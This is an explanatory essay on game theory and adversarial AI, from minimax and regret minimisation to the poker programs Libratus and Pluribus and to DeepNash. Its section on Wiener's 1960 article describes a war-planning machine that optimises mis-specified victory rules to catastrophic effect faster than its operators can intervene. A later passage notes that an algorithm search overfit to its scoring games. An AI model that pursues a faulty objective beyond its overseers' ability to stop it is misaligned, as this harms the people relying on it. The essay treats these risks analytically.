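# Game theory in programming AI for competition and war, and the risks of optimising for adversarial play

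## Games, payoffs and equilibrium strategies, and Wiener's warning of 1960

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A firm setting a price must predict what its rivals will charge, and a commander placing a garrison must predict where the enemy will strike, while the rivals and the enemy try to predict what the firm and the commander will do. The mathematician John von Neumann proved the subject's founding theorem in 1928, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first full treatment, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Military researchers were among its early users.

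Programs built on game theory now match or beat the best human players at poker, Go and some board war games, and armed forces want similar methods for air combat, planning and advice in a crisis. Such a program searches for a strategy that scores well against an opponent trying to lower its score. The programmer must first supply the scoring rules and, usually, some assumption about the opponent. More computing will not correct a mistake in either, and can make the results worse, because a stronger search is better at finding whatever the faulty rules reward.

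### Guarding two sites

In mathematics, a game has players, a list of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that record how good an outcome is for each player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph translating between game theory and machine learning, uses only these elements in its formal definition, in which each player picks an action and the rules return one number per player. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-handed poker, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. In a general-sum game they don't have to, so both sides can gain or both can lose.

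Here is a zero-sum game small enough to solve by hand. A defender has two sites, A worth 3 and B worth 1, and enough troops to guard one of them. An attacker can strike one site. The attacker takes it if it is unguarded and gets nothing otherwise. The defender's losses are these:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Defender guards B** | 3 | 0 |

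Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer written at the American research institute RAND, set the same problem with the same values. (Hardly anyone outside specialist and especially military research knew the subject at the time, according to RAND's page on *The Compleat Strategyst* (2007).)

A defender who makes the same choice every day will lose something to an attacker who discovers it. If the troops always guard A, the attacker will take B every day. If they always guard B, the attacker will take A, which is worse because A is worth three times as much. The defender can avoid this predictability with a mixed strategy, a plan for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

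If the defender guards A with probability *p*, an attacker expects to gain 3(1 − *p*) by striking A and *p* by striking B. The attacker does better at B if *p* is 0.9, gaining 0.9 on average, and better at A if *p* is 0.5, gaining 1.5. In each case the better strike is the attacker's best response, the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. To minimise the expected loss from the best response, the defender chooses the *p* that makes the expected gain from both strikes equal. Solving 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 3/4, and the expected loss is then 3/4 wherever the attacker strikes.

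By the same reasoning, the attacker should strike A one time in four and B three times in four. The attacker favours B, the poorer site, because the troops are usually at A. If the attacker struck A any more often, the defender would do better to stay there for good. At these frequencies, neither side gains by changing its plan alone. Such a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that the players may mix.

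Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against the strategy than against equilibrium play. Always guarding A allows a worst loss of 1, compared with 3/4 under equilibrium play, so its exploitability is 1/4. Tossing a coin between the sites allows a worst loss of 1.5, so its exploitability is 3/4. Randomising with the wrong odds can therefore be worse than always guarding the same site.

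*The Compleat Strategyst* gives a good defence of leaving a military decision to a chance device, which some readers will find irresponsible. It points out that all the reasoning is done earlier, when somebody assesses the payoffs and computes the odds, and that the device only hides the result. With the device, the defender has to keep only today's draw secret. The attacker gains nothing from knowing the 3/4 figure or from having a complete record of where the troops stood on every past day.

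### The minimax theorem

That the defender's calculation and the attacker's calculation meet at the same number, 3/4, is no accident of this example. Suppose first that neither side may mix. The defender can hold the loss to 1, by guarding A, and can promise nothing better. The attacker cannot be sure of gaining anything, since either strike may run into the guard. Between 0 and 1 the outcome is up for grabs. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that mixing closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If *x* is one player's mixed strategy, *y* the opponent's, and *u*(*x*, *y*) the expected payoff to the player who chooses *x*, then

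$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v.$$

The left-hand side is the most a player can guarantee even if the opponent learns the mix and replies optimally. The middle expression is the lowest upper limit the opponent can put on that player's payoff. By the theorem, the two are equal, and the number they share, *v*, is the value of the game. For the defender, whose losses are counted as negative payoffs, *v* is −3/4. Williams counted the worth of what was left standing, out of a total of 4, and so reported 3¼.

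This result is very convenient for programmers because it gives them a target that does not depend on who the opponent is. If a program's exploitability is zero, no opponent can hold it below *v* on average. If a game has several equilibria, they all give the same value, and a player can use a strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. For a game that fits in a table, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, will find an equilibrium strategy.

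Equilibrium strategies have a drawback against weak opponents. In the two-site game, the defender who guards A three days in four loses 3/4 on average whether the attacker is brilliant or hopeless. In larger games, an opponent's blunders often do benefit an equilibrium player, but the player does not try to exploit them. *The Compleat Strategyst* calls the theory conservative because its user assumes the enemy is neither ignorant nor stupid, and so gives up whatever could be gained by exploiting those weaknesses.

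### The right answer to the wrong game

Now suppose the planners gave site B a value of 1, but it houses the radio link on which everything else depends and is really worth 6. The program still recommends guarding A three-quarters of the time. An attacker who knows about the radio link strikes B every time and finds it unguarded three times in four, so the true expected loss is 3/4 of 6, or 4.5. With the correct value, the two strikes would balance at 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p*, so the defender should guard A only a third of the time, and the worst expected loss would be 2.

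| Share of time guarding A | Worst loss if B is worth 1 | Worst loss if B is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 6 |
| 3/4 (computed from the wrong score) | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 1/2 (coin toss) | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 (computed from the right score) | 2 | 2 |
| Never | 3 | 3 |

The coin toss would have been safer than the planners' optimal plan, although by their reckoning it was a poor one. No test that used their own numbers would have revealed anything wrong, because by those numbers the optimal plan's exploitability is zero. The figure of 4.5 assumes that the attacker knows better than the defender what B is worth. If the attacker shared the mistake and kept to the mix of one strike on A for every three on B, the true loss would average about 3.6, still well above 2.

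Williams described a version of this problem in *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954). A payoff in a table is usually an average over chance events, and two outcomes with the same average can affect a player very differently. An even chance of winning or losing 1 averages zero, and so does an even chance of winning or losing 1,000, but a player with limited means may go broke in a single round of the second. The planners in such a case have scored outcomes in a convenient unit, such as dollars or lives, without settling what the outcomes are worth to them. Williams recommends devising a better scale of values, but once each side's payoffs reflect what that side cares about, they will probably no longer be equal and opposite, in which case the game is not zero-sum and the minimax theorem does not apply to it.

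### When an equilibrium is bad for everyone

What goes missing outside zero-sum games is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player can cooperate with the other or defect. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
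| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response either way, and since the table is symmetrical, the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3. If "defect" means building a new weapon and "cooperate" means holding back, the table describes a simple arms race.

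A programmer who applies the habits of zero-sum games to the prisoner's dilemma will misjudge which programs do well. Garrido-Merchán points out that a diagnostic for exploitability would give a score of zero to two programs that defect against each other and 2 to two programs that cooperate, since either cooperator could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching. The cooperators therefore score worse, even though they earn three times as much as the defectors. Repetition can soften the dilemma, because players who expect to meet again can make their cooperation depend on how the other behaved last time. But the future meetings have to be built into the game, and a program trained to win single encounters does not take them into account.

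General-sum games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. If one hunter plays for the better equilibrium and the other for the safer one, the first gets only 1, even though each has followed an equilibrium strategy. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. The game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will swerve, has the same problem with much higher stakes. Computing an equilibrium and playing it is therefore a sound approach to two-player poker, but it is not enough for most dealings between states.

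### Programs that learn to play

Most interesting games are far too large to write out as a table, so programs have to find their strategies another way. One way is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The programmer describes the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a corridor of three cells. A step works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place, entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The middle cell then has a value of about 0.98 and the left-hand cell about 0.86, and the best policy is to walk right. Someone who knows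 all the probabilities can calculate these values directly. A learning program starts without the probabilities, so it tries actions, observes the rewards, and revises its estimates until it can tell which actions are better. The reward has the same role as the payoff in the two-site game, and a programmer can get it wrong in the same way.

Self-play is training a program on games against itself or its earlier versions. It suits zero-sum games particularly well, because each game ends in a single number that is the reward for one side and, with its sign reversed, for the other. The programmer needs no library of human games, and the opposition gets stronger as the program does. However, a learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process only while its opponent's strategy is fixed, and in self-play the opponent keeps changing. Two programs that learn the two-site game, and can each represent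 only a fixed choice, can therefore cycle indefinitely. If the defender settles on A, the attacker learns to strike B. The defender then moves to B, the attacker switches to A, and the defender goes back to A. Garrido-Merchán warns engineers that a flat learning curve in such a run is a sign of cycling, although it looks just like convergence. Regret minimisation, the method behind the strong poker programs, deals with this by averaging over the whole history of play.

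### Wiener's article

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised most of the worries about such programs when there were at most a handful of them. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Wiener's cybernetics grew out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Automation was then spreading quickly. Hong counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May.

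Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began his discussion of games by setting aside von Neumann's theory. He wrote that it works for ticktacktoe, where a player can survey every possibility. In checkers, nobody can trace each side's best replies through to the end of the game, and even if somebody could, there would be no reason to think that the result was the best policy against an opponent with the same limitations. His example was the British admiral Horatio Nelson, who knew from previous battles how inexperienced the continental navies were and took risks that would have been reckless against an equal. If Nelson had assumed that the enemy would use the best possible strategy, Wiener argued, he would have condemned himself to a long, indecisive and perhaps losing war. Wiener gave a similar example of Napoleon, who profited in Italy from knowing how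 rigid the Austrian general Wurmser was.

The two-site game can be used to measure the gains and risks of boldness like Nelson's. Suppose the record shows that the attacker is greedy and strikes A 60 per cent of the time. A defender who guards A every day then loses only 0.4 a day on average, compared with 0.75 under the equilibrium plan. Guarding A every day remains the better choice as long as the attacker strikes A more than a quarter of the time, but the defender loses 1 a day if the attacker notices and strikes only B. Wiener was right that assuming a perfect enemy can lead to greater losses. His alternative, however, requires a good record of the enemy's habits and some confidence that they will last. Nelson had both, but by Wiener's own account the people preparing for a nuclear war had neither.

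Wiener had in mind the checkers program of Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In its simple form, such a program assigns numerical weights to factors like pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have gone best with winning. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time it could play better than the person who wrote it, having started from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors with unspecified weights. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours and noted that the program was still clumsy in endgames. Contemporaries oversold the result he was building on. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone but adds that it never lived up to its billing.

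Wiener went straight from checkers to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program "the pushing of the button". Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to train on some kind of wargame, a structured simulation of conflict, as officers already did. A wargame needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well arrive at a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including national survival. The mis-scored site B illustrates the same problem, with a radio link at stake instead of a country. A wrong score and a capable search are enough to produce this result,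 even if the machine works correctly and has no desires of its own.

Wiener argued that to stop a machine, its operators need both a working switch and timely knowledge that something is going wrong. He compared operators without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they receive no signals about where their limbs are. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, they may understand what it was doing only after it has finished. Knowledge can also come too late when the process is slow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that when people cannot step in before the action is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine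 is the one they really desire.

Wiener also compared such machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he argued that these aims conflict. The analogy is the least rigorous part of the article, because his push-button argument depends on a machine that is perfectly obedient and follows its rules for victory to the letter.

Newspapers picked up the story, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Samuel objected strongly in a reply that *Science* printed in September 1960, which is excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer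 laid down.

This is hard to dispute as a statement about how computers work, but it does not refute Wiener's main argument. The program that guards the wrong site also does exactly what its programmer told it to do. The two men really disagreed about whether the people who write the rules can foresee the consequences. Samuel's own program makes his position harder to defend, since he chose the list of factors, let the machine set the weights, and then lost to it. But a lost game of checkers harms nobody, and Wiener had no example of a learning machine that had done real damage.

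In draft comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. But he endorsed Wiener's remark from the early 1950s that the danger in machines is "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to the warning about victory rules. The developments Samuel cited were smaller and faster circuits, office data processing and the slow arrival of the automatic factory, none of which involves putting a learning machine in charge of a war.

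## Poker: computing a strategy that no opponent can exploit

In poker, each player bets on cards that the others can't see. Chess and checkers have no such hidden information, and the standard way of programming them fails in games that have it.

The standard way to choose a move is look-ahead search. A chess program plays out sequences of moves to some depth, estimates the value of each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best position the opponent will allow. This works because a chess position has the same value however the players reached it. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), use rock-paper-scissors to show why the same search can fail when players hide information, because the value of a choice can then depend on how often the player makes it. Suppose a program chooses first, hides its choice, and searches one move ahead. It assumes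 that its opponent will reply with the equilibrium strategy, picking each option a third of the time. Against that strategy rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero, so the program could choose rock every time. An opponent who notices can then win every game by playing paper.

A bet in poker has the same property. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips, and one player has either a hand that is sure to win or a hand that is sure to lose, with equal chances. This player may bet 2 chips, and the opponent must then either match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). The bettor always bets the winning hand. Betting the losing hand is a bluff, which wins 2 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls. If the bettor bluffs with fewer than half of the losing hands, calling loses money on average, so an opponent who knows this will fold and every bluff wins 2. If the bettor bluffs with more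 than half of them, the opponent should always call, and every bluff loses 2. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the bettor bluffs, even when the cards and the pot are the same.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that hidden information also means the best strategy late in a hand may depend on what the player would have done in situations that never arose. For example, how to interpret a large bet on the last round depends on whether the player would have raised earlier with strong cards or kept quiet with them.

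### Regret matching

A poker program therefore has to find good frequencies for all its actions together. The strong programs do this with regret matching, a rule for repeated play. *CFR-p* (2023), a paper on two-player mahjong, credits the rule to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who introduced it in 2000. After each round, the player calculates its regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the one it chose, given what the opponent did. The player keeps a running total of regret for each action and, in the next round, picks an action at random with probability proportional to its positive total. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

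In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The player opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. Suppose that the player then draws scissors and loses to rock:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after rock loses to paper | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Next strategy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret after scissors loses to rock | 1 | 2 | 0 |
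| Running total | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Next strategy | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When both players follow this rule, their strategies may never settle. Each keeps shifting towards whatever would have beaten the other's past play, like the learners that chase each other between sites A and B. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, the average of all the strategies a player has used settles on an equilibrium.

The proof is short. Let *ū* be player 1's average payoff per round. Suppose that neither player's average regret is above a small number ε, so that no single fixed strategy would have earned either of them more than ε a round extra. Playing a fixed strategy against each of the opponent's past strategies in turn earns the same, on average, as playing it against their average. If *x̄* and *ȳ* are the two players' average strategies, it follows that

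$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \le \bar u + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_y u(\bar x,y) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon.$$

So *x̄* guarantees player 1 at least *ū* − ε, and *ȳ* limits player 1 to at most *ū* + ε. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone, and regret matching drives ε towards zero as more rounds are played. The argument works only for zero-sum games, because it uses the same *ū* for both players. In a general-sum game each player has a separate average payoff, so the two bounds no longer converge to one number.

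### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A hand of poker is a long series of choices, so a table with a row for every complete plan would be impossibly large. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to apply regret matching to each choice separately. Nearly all strong poker programs since then have been based on this method, called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

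CFR works on decision points. A decision point groups together all the situations that look the same to the player who must act: the same cards in hand and the same bets so far, whatever the opponent holds. The program starts by playing at random against itself. On each pass, at each decision point *I*, it works out what each action *a* would earn if the player took it there and otherwise kept to the current strategy, and subtracts what the current strategy earns from that point. It multiplies the difference by a weight and adds the result to a running total. After *T* passes the total is

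$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{-i}^{\,t}(I)\,\bigl[u_i^{\,t}(I,a)-u_i^{\,t}(I)\bigr].$$

The bracket contains the difference in player *i*'s payoff. The weight π₋ᵢ is the probability that the opponent's choices and the deal would lead to this decision point if player *i* were trying to reach it. The program then applies regret matching to the totals at each decision point and makes another pass.

The weight is small for situations that the opponent and the cards rarely produce. It leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a situation because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the program must keep learning about situations it seldom enters. If a player had stopped raising, a weight that included the player's own choices would be zero everywhere after a raise, and the program would never discover that raising had become profitable. The program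 does use the player's own probabilities at the end, when it averages its strategies. At each decision point, strategies that were more likely to lead the player there count for more.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. Each of those regrets shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of passes, so four times as many passes halve the guaranteed error. They tested the method on two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. They cut the game from about 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹² by grouping similar cards, and ran 2 billion passes in under two weeks on four processors. A best-responding opponent could then win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who folds every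 hand.

Zinkevich and colleagues warn that this figure applies only inside the simplified game. An opponent who can distinguish between hands that the program treats as the same might win more. Similarly, the planners who undervalued site B had a plan with zero exploitability in the game as they had written it down.

### Libratus

In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for any computer to visit even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) describes how Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program at Carnegie Mellon University, handled this.

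Before the match, Libratus solved a smaller version of the game. Brown and Sandholm allowed only some bet sizes, since a bet of $101 is hardly different from a bet of $100, and grouped similar hands. On the last betting round they put 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. The program then ran a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through all of them. This produced a "blueprint" strategy that was detailed in the first two betting rounds and rough in the last two.

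Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third betting round, or sooner if few enough possibilities remained, it built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it during play. Earlier programs did something similar but assumed that the opponent followed the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus's model let the opponent choose, for each hand they might hold, between playing on and accepting a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. Libratus then had to find a strategy under which playing on was hardly ever better than the payment. If the opponent bet an amount missing from the model, Libratus added it and solved the model again.

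Brown and Sandholm tested the idea on poker variants small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Rest of the hand solved without the exit | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
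| Rest of the hand solved with the exit | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Leaving out the exit gave the best result in one game, but in another it was nearly ten times worse than doing nothing. With the exit, exploitability fell by more than a factor of four in all three games.

Each night, the third part of Libratus identified the bet sizes that its opponents had used most in the first betting round and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed equilibrium replies to these and added the finished ones by morning. Opponents who probed for gaps during the day therefore helped determine which gaps the program repaired.

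In the January 2017 match, four professionals who specialised in the two-player game played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days and shared a $200,000 prize pool according to their results. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and finished ahead of each of the four. Brown and Sandholm give a *p*-value of 0.0002 on the assumption that the hands were independent. They weren't quite, since the program changed overnight and the players were trying to adapt to it, but it would take a lot of dependence to explain such a result. The blueprint could not have done this alone, since it lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 ± 15 in the same units, while the full system beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28.

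Nobody has shown that Libratus is unexploitable. It used estimates for its payments because strict upper limits had made earlier programs too cautious, and the theorem behind it allows extra exploitability of up to twice the largest error in those estimates. The theorem also assumes that players remember everything they have seen. The blueprint's simplified game left out information about some earlier cards to save memory, and *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that CFR's usual bound on regret can fail in such games. The main evidence that Libratus is hard to exploit in the full-size game is that four very good players failed to find a way to beat it in 20 days.

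### Pluribus and limited look-ahead

Two years later Brown and Sandholm, working with Facebook, presented Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. It also starts from a blueprint, which took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. But with six players, solving to the end of the hand takes too long, so Pluribus stops its search partway and estimates the value of the positions it has reached.

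To do so, Pluribus lets every player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it tilted towards folding, calling or raising. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) described an earlier form of this method for two players. In rock-paper-scissors, a program considering always playing rock would have to account for an opponent who can switch to paper, so it would no longer score rock at zero. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because otherwise its bets would give its cards away.

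Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments, each of 10,000 hands, and applied a statistical correction that removes part of the luck. The margins are again in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Opponents | Pluribus's margin | Standard error | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Two professionals, each alone against five copies | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
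| Darren Elias only | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Chris Ferguson only | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

Facebook AI put the first result at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and said that professionals consider this a decisive margin. The statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the *p*-value comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was ahead. A two-tailed test would roughly double it to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The result against Ferguson is not significant on either test. Together, the two experiments are fair evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, but the evidence for Libratus, after 120,000 hands, was much stronger.

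### What the guarantee covers

In two-player poker, when the players alternate seats, the minimax theorem means an exact equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, though it can still lose a run of hands.

This protection disappears with three players, even if the game is still zero-sum. In one such game, three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, each averages zero and nobody gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two of them always show heads, whether by agreement or by habit, the third, still tossing a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 a round.

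Players can also do badly if they choose different equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium. But if each player works out a different even spacing and takes a place in it, the players probably won't be evenly spaced. Computing an equilibrium is also much harder outside two-player zero-sum games, and CFR may not find one.

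Brown and Sandholm accept this and say that their aim with six players was to beat good human players consistently. Their experiments didn't test Pluribus against a coalition. The professionals played under aliases and weren't told who else was at the table, and the copies of Pluribus could not collude. Coalitions matter a good deal in the possible applications listed in the Libratus paper, including negotiation and military planning.

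### Playing safe and exploiting mistakes

Libratus and Pluribus mostly did not exploit their opponents' weaknesses as Wiener's Nelson did, and so gave up the extra profit. Departing from equilibrium would have left them open to exploitation by any opponent who noticed, and the known methods for learning an opponent's habits need more hands than a match provides. Pluribus plays the same strategy against everyone. Libratus used its opponents' bets to decide which gaps in its strategy to repair, but nearly always repaired them with replies meant to work against any opponent. A test during Libratus's development shows the trade-off on a small scale. When Brown and Sandholm deleted the blueprint's rarest actions in the later rounds and made similar adjustments, its result against Baby Tartanian8 went from −8 ± 15 to 18 ± 21. They left this step out of the final program's later rounds because it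 makes play more predictable and so easier to exploit.

Experience with other games partly supports their caution. Programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and people then learned to beat the programs. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may have happened because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus had no such guarantee either, but its winnings stayed fairly steady over the 12 days of its main experiment, which suggests that the professionals hadn't found a weakness.

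Researchers still want programs that can exploit weak opponents without becoming exploitable themselves. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that learns from the history of many hands to exploit deliberately flawed opponents, and still holds up against equilibrium play. But the results are for Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, two toy games with a handful of cards, where an opponent's habits show up much sooner than in the full game.

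### Poker programs and language models in 2026

Equilibrium programs have kept improving. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that their company's program beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The program also beat every language model they tested by a wide margin. These models, which are AI systems trained on text, had received no special preparation for poker.

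Knowing poker theory was evidently not enough. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a model that held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. They wrote software that reads the cards and the betting correctly, picks out the relevant advice from rules written by expert players, and limits the model to reasonable actions. The software reduced GPT-5.5's loss to the GTO Wizard program from 132 ± 25 a hand to 57 ± 21, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 ± 44 to 80 ± 29. With it, both did better than Slumbot, and neither ran an equilibrium calculation during play. However, the method still depends indirectly on such calculations, because the experts who wrote the rules had spent years studying their results.

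*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of 900,000 two-player hands between ten language models available in February 2026. The organisers instructed each model to play the equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. To make exploitation easier, they showed both players' cards after every hand and let the models read back over as many as 99 earlier hands. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and was the only model to win most of its matches against every opponent. Grok 4 came third with 271, despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because it won heavily against weak ones, above all GPT-5 mini. An equilibrium player would have avoided the losing records and probably won less from GPT-5 mini. The tournament ranks the models against each other but doesn't measure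 how exploitable any of them is.

Language models have been more useful for designing the algorithms. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. They started from a standard variant of CFR and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 passes on four small games. The winning version had the lowest exploitability of all the methods compared on 15 of 18 games, most of which were not used in the search. One of its most important changes was to leave the first 500 passes out of the average, so that poor early strategies didn't worsen it.

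The search had also added complications that helped mainly on the four games used for scoring. When the researchers stripped the algorithm down to three basic changes, it did worse on those four and slightly better on the others.

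## Stratego: learning a war game with hidden pieces by self-play

In two-player hold'em, a player's two hidden cards can be any of 1,326 combinations, few enough for a program to work out what it would do with each one before it bets. Stratego, a board game in which two armies try to capture each other's flag, has far more hidden information, so the search methods behind Libratus and Pluribus do not work for it.

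Each player has 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, with two lakes in the middle that no piece can enter. The players first arrange their pieces in secret on the four rows nearest to them. Most pieces have a rank, from the Marshal (10) down to the eight Scouts (2) and the Spy (1). The Flag and the six Bombs never move. The players then take turns moving one piece by one square, though a Scout can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line. Each player can see where the enemy's pieces are but not which pieces they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both are revealed and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both leave if their ranks are equal. But the Spy captures the Marshal if the Spy attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag.

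*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible states at about 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit hold'em. The poker methods are ruled out because one army can be arranged in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways, and at the start of a game any of them is possible. A program that checked a billion arrangements a second would need more than three million times the age of the universe to check them all. Counterfactual regret minimisation would also run out of storage, because it keeps a running total for every action at every decision point. Perolat and colleagues note that, with compression, it has handled games with up to 10¹⁴ decision points.

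### DeepNash and the moving reference

DeepNash, the program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, learned Stratego by self-play, without any human games. Its neural network takes in the board, a summary of what each piece could still be, and the last 40 moves, and outputs a probability for each action. The program does not search or keep track of possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.

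Plain self-play can cycle, as the two learners did at sites A and B. The same happens in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If each player keeps shifting probability towards whichever side is currently doing better, their strategies circle the equilibrium without ever settling there.

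Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepNash, adds the friction. It gives each player a reference strategy and fines the player for departing from it. During training, player *i*'s payoff becomes

$$r^i_{\text{new}} = r^i-\eta\log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{ref}}(a^i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{ref}}(a^{-i})}.$$

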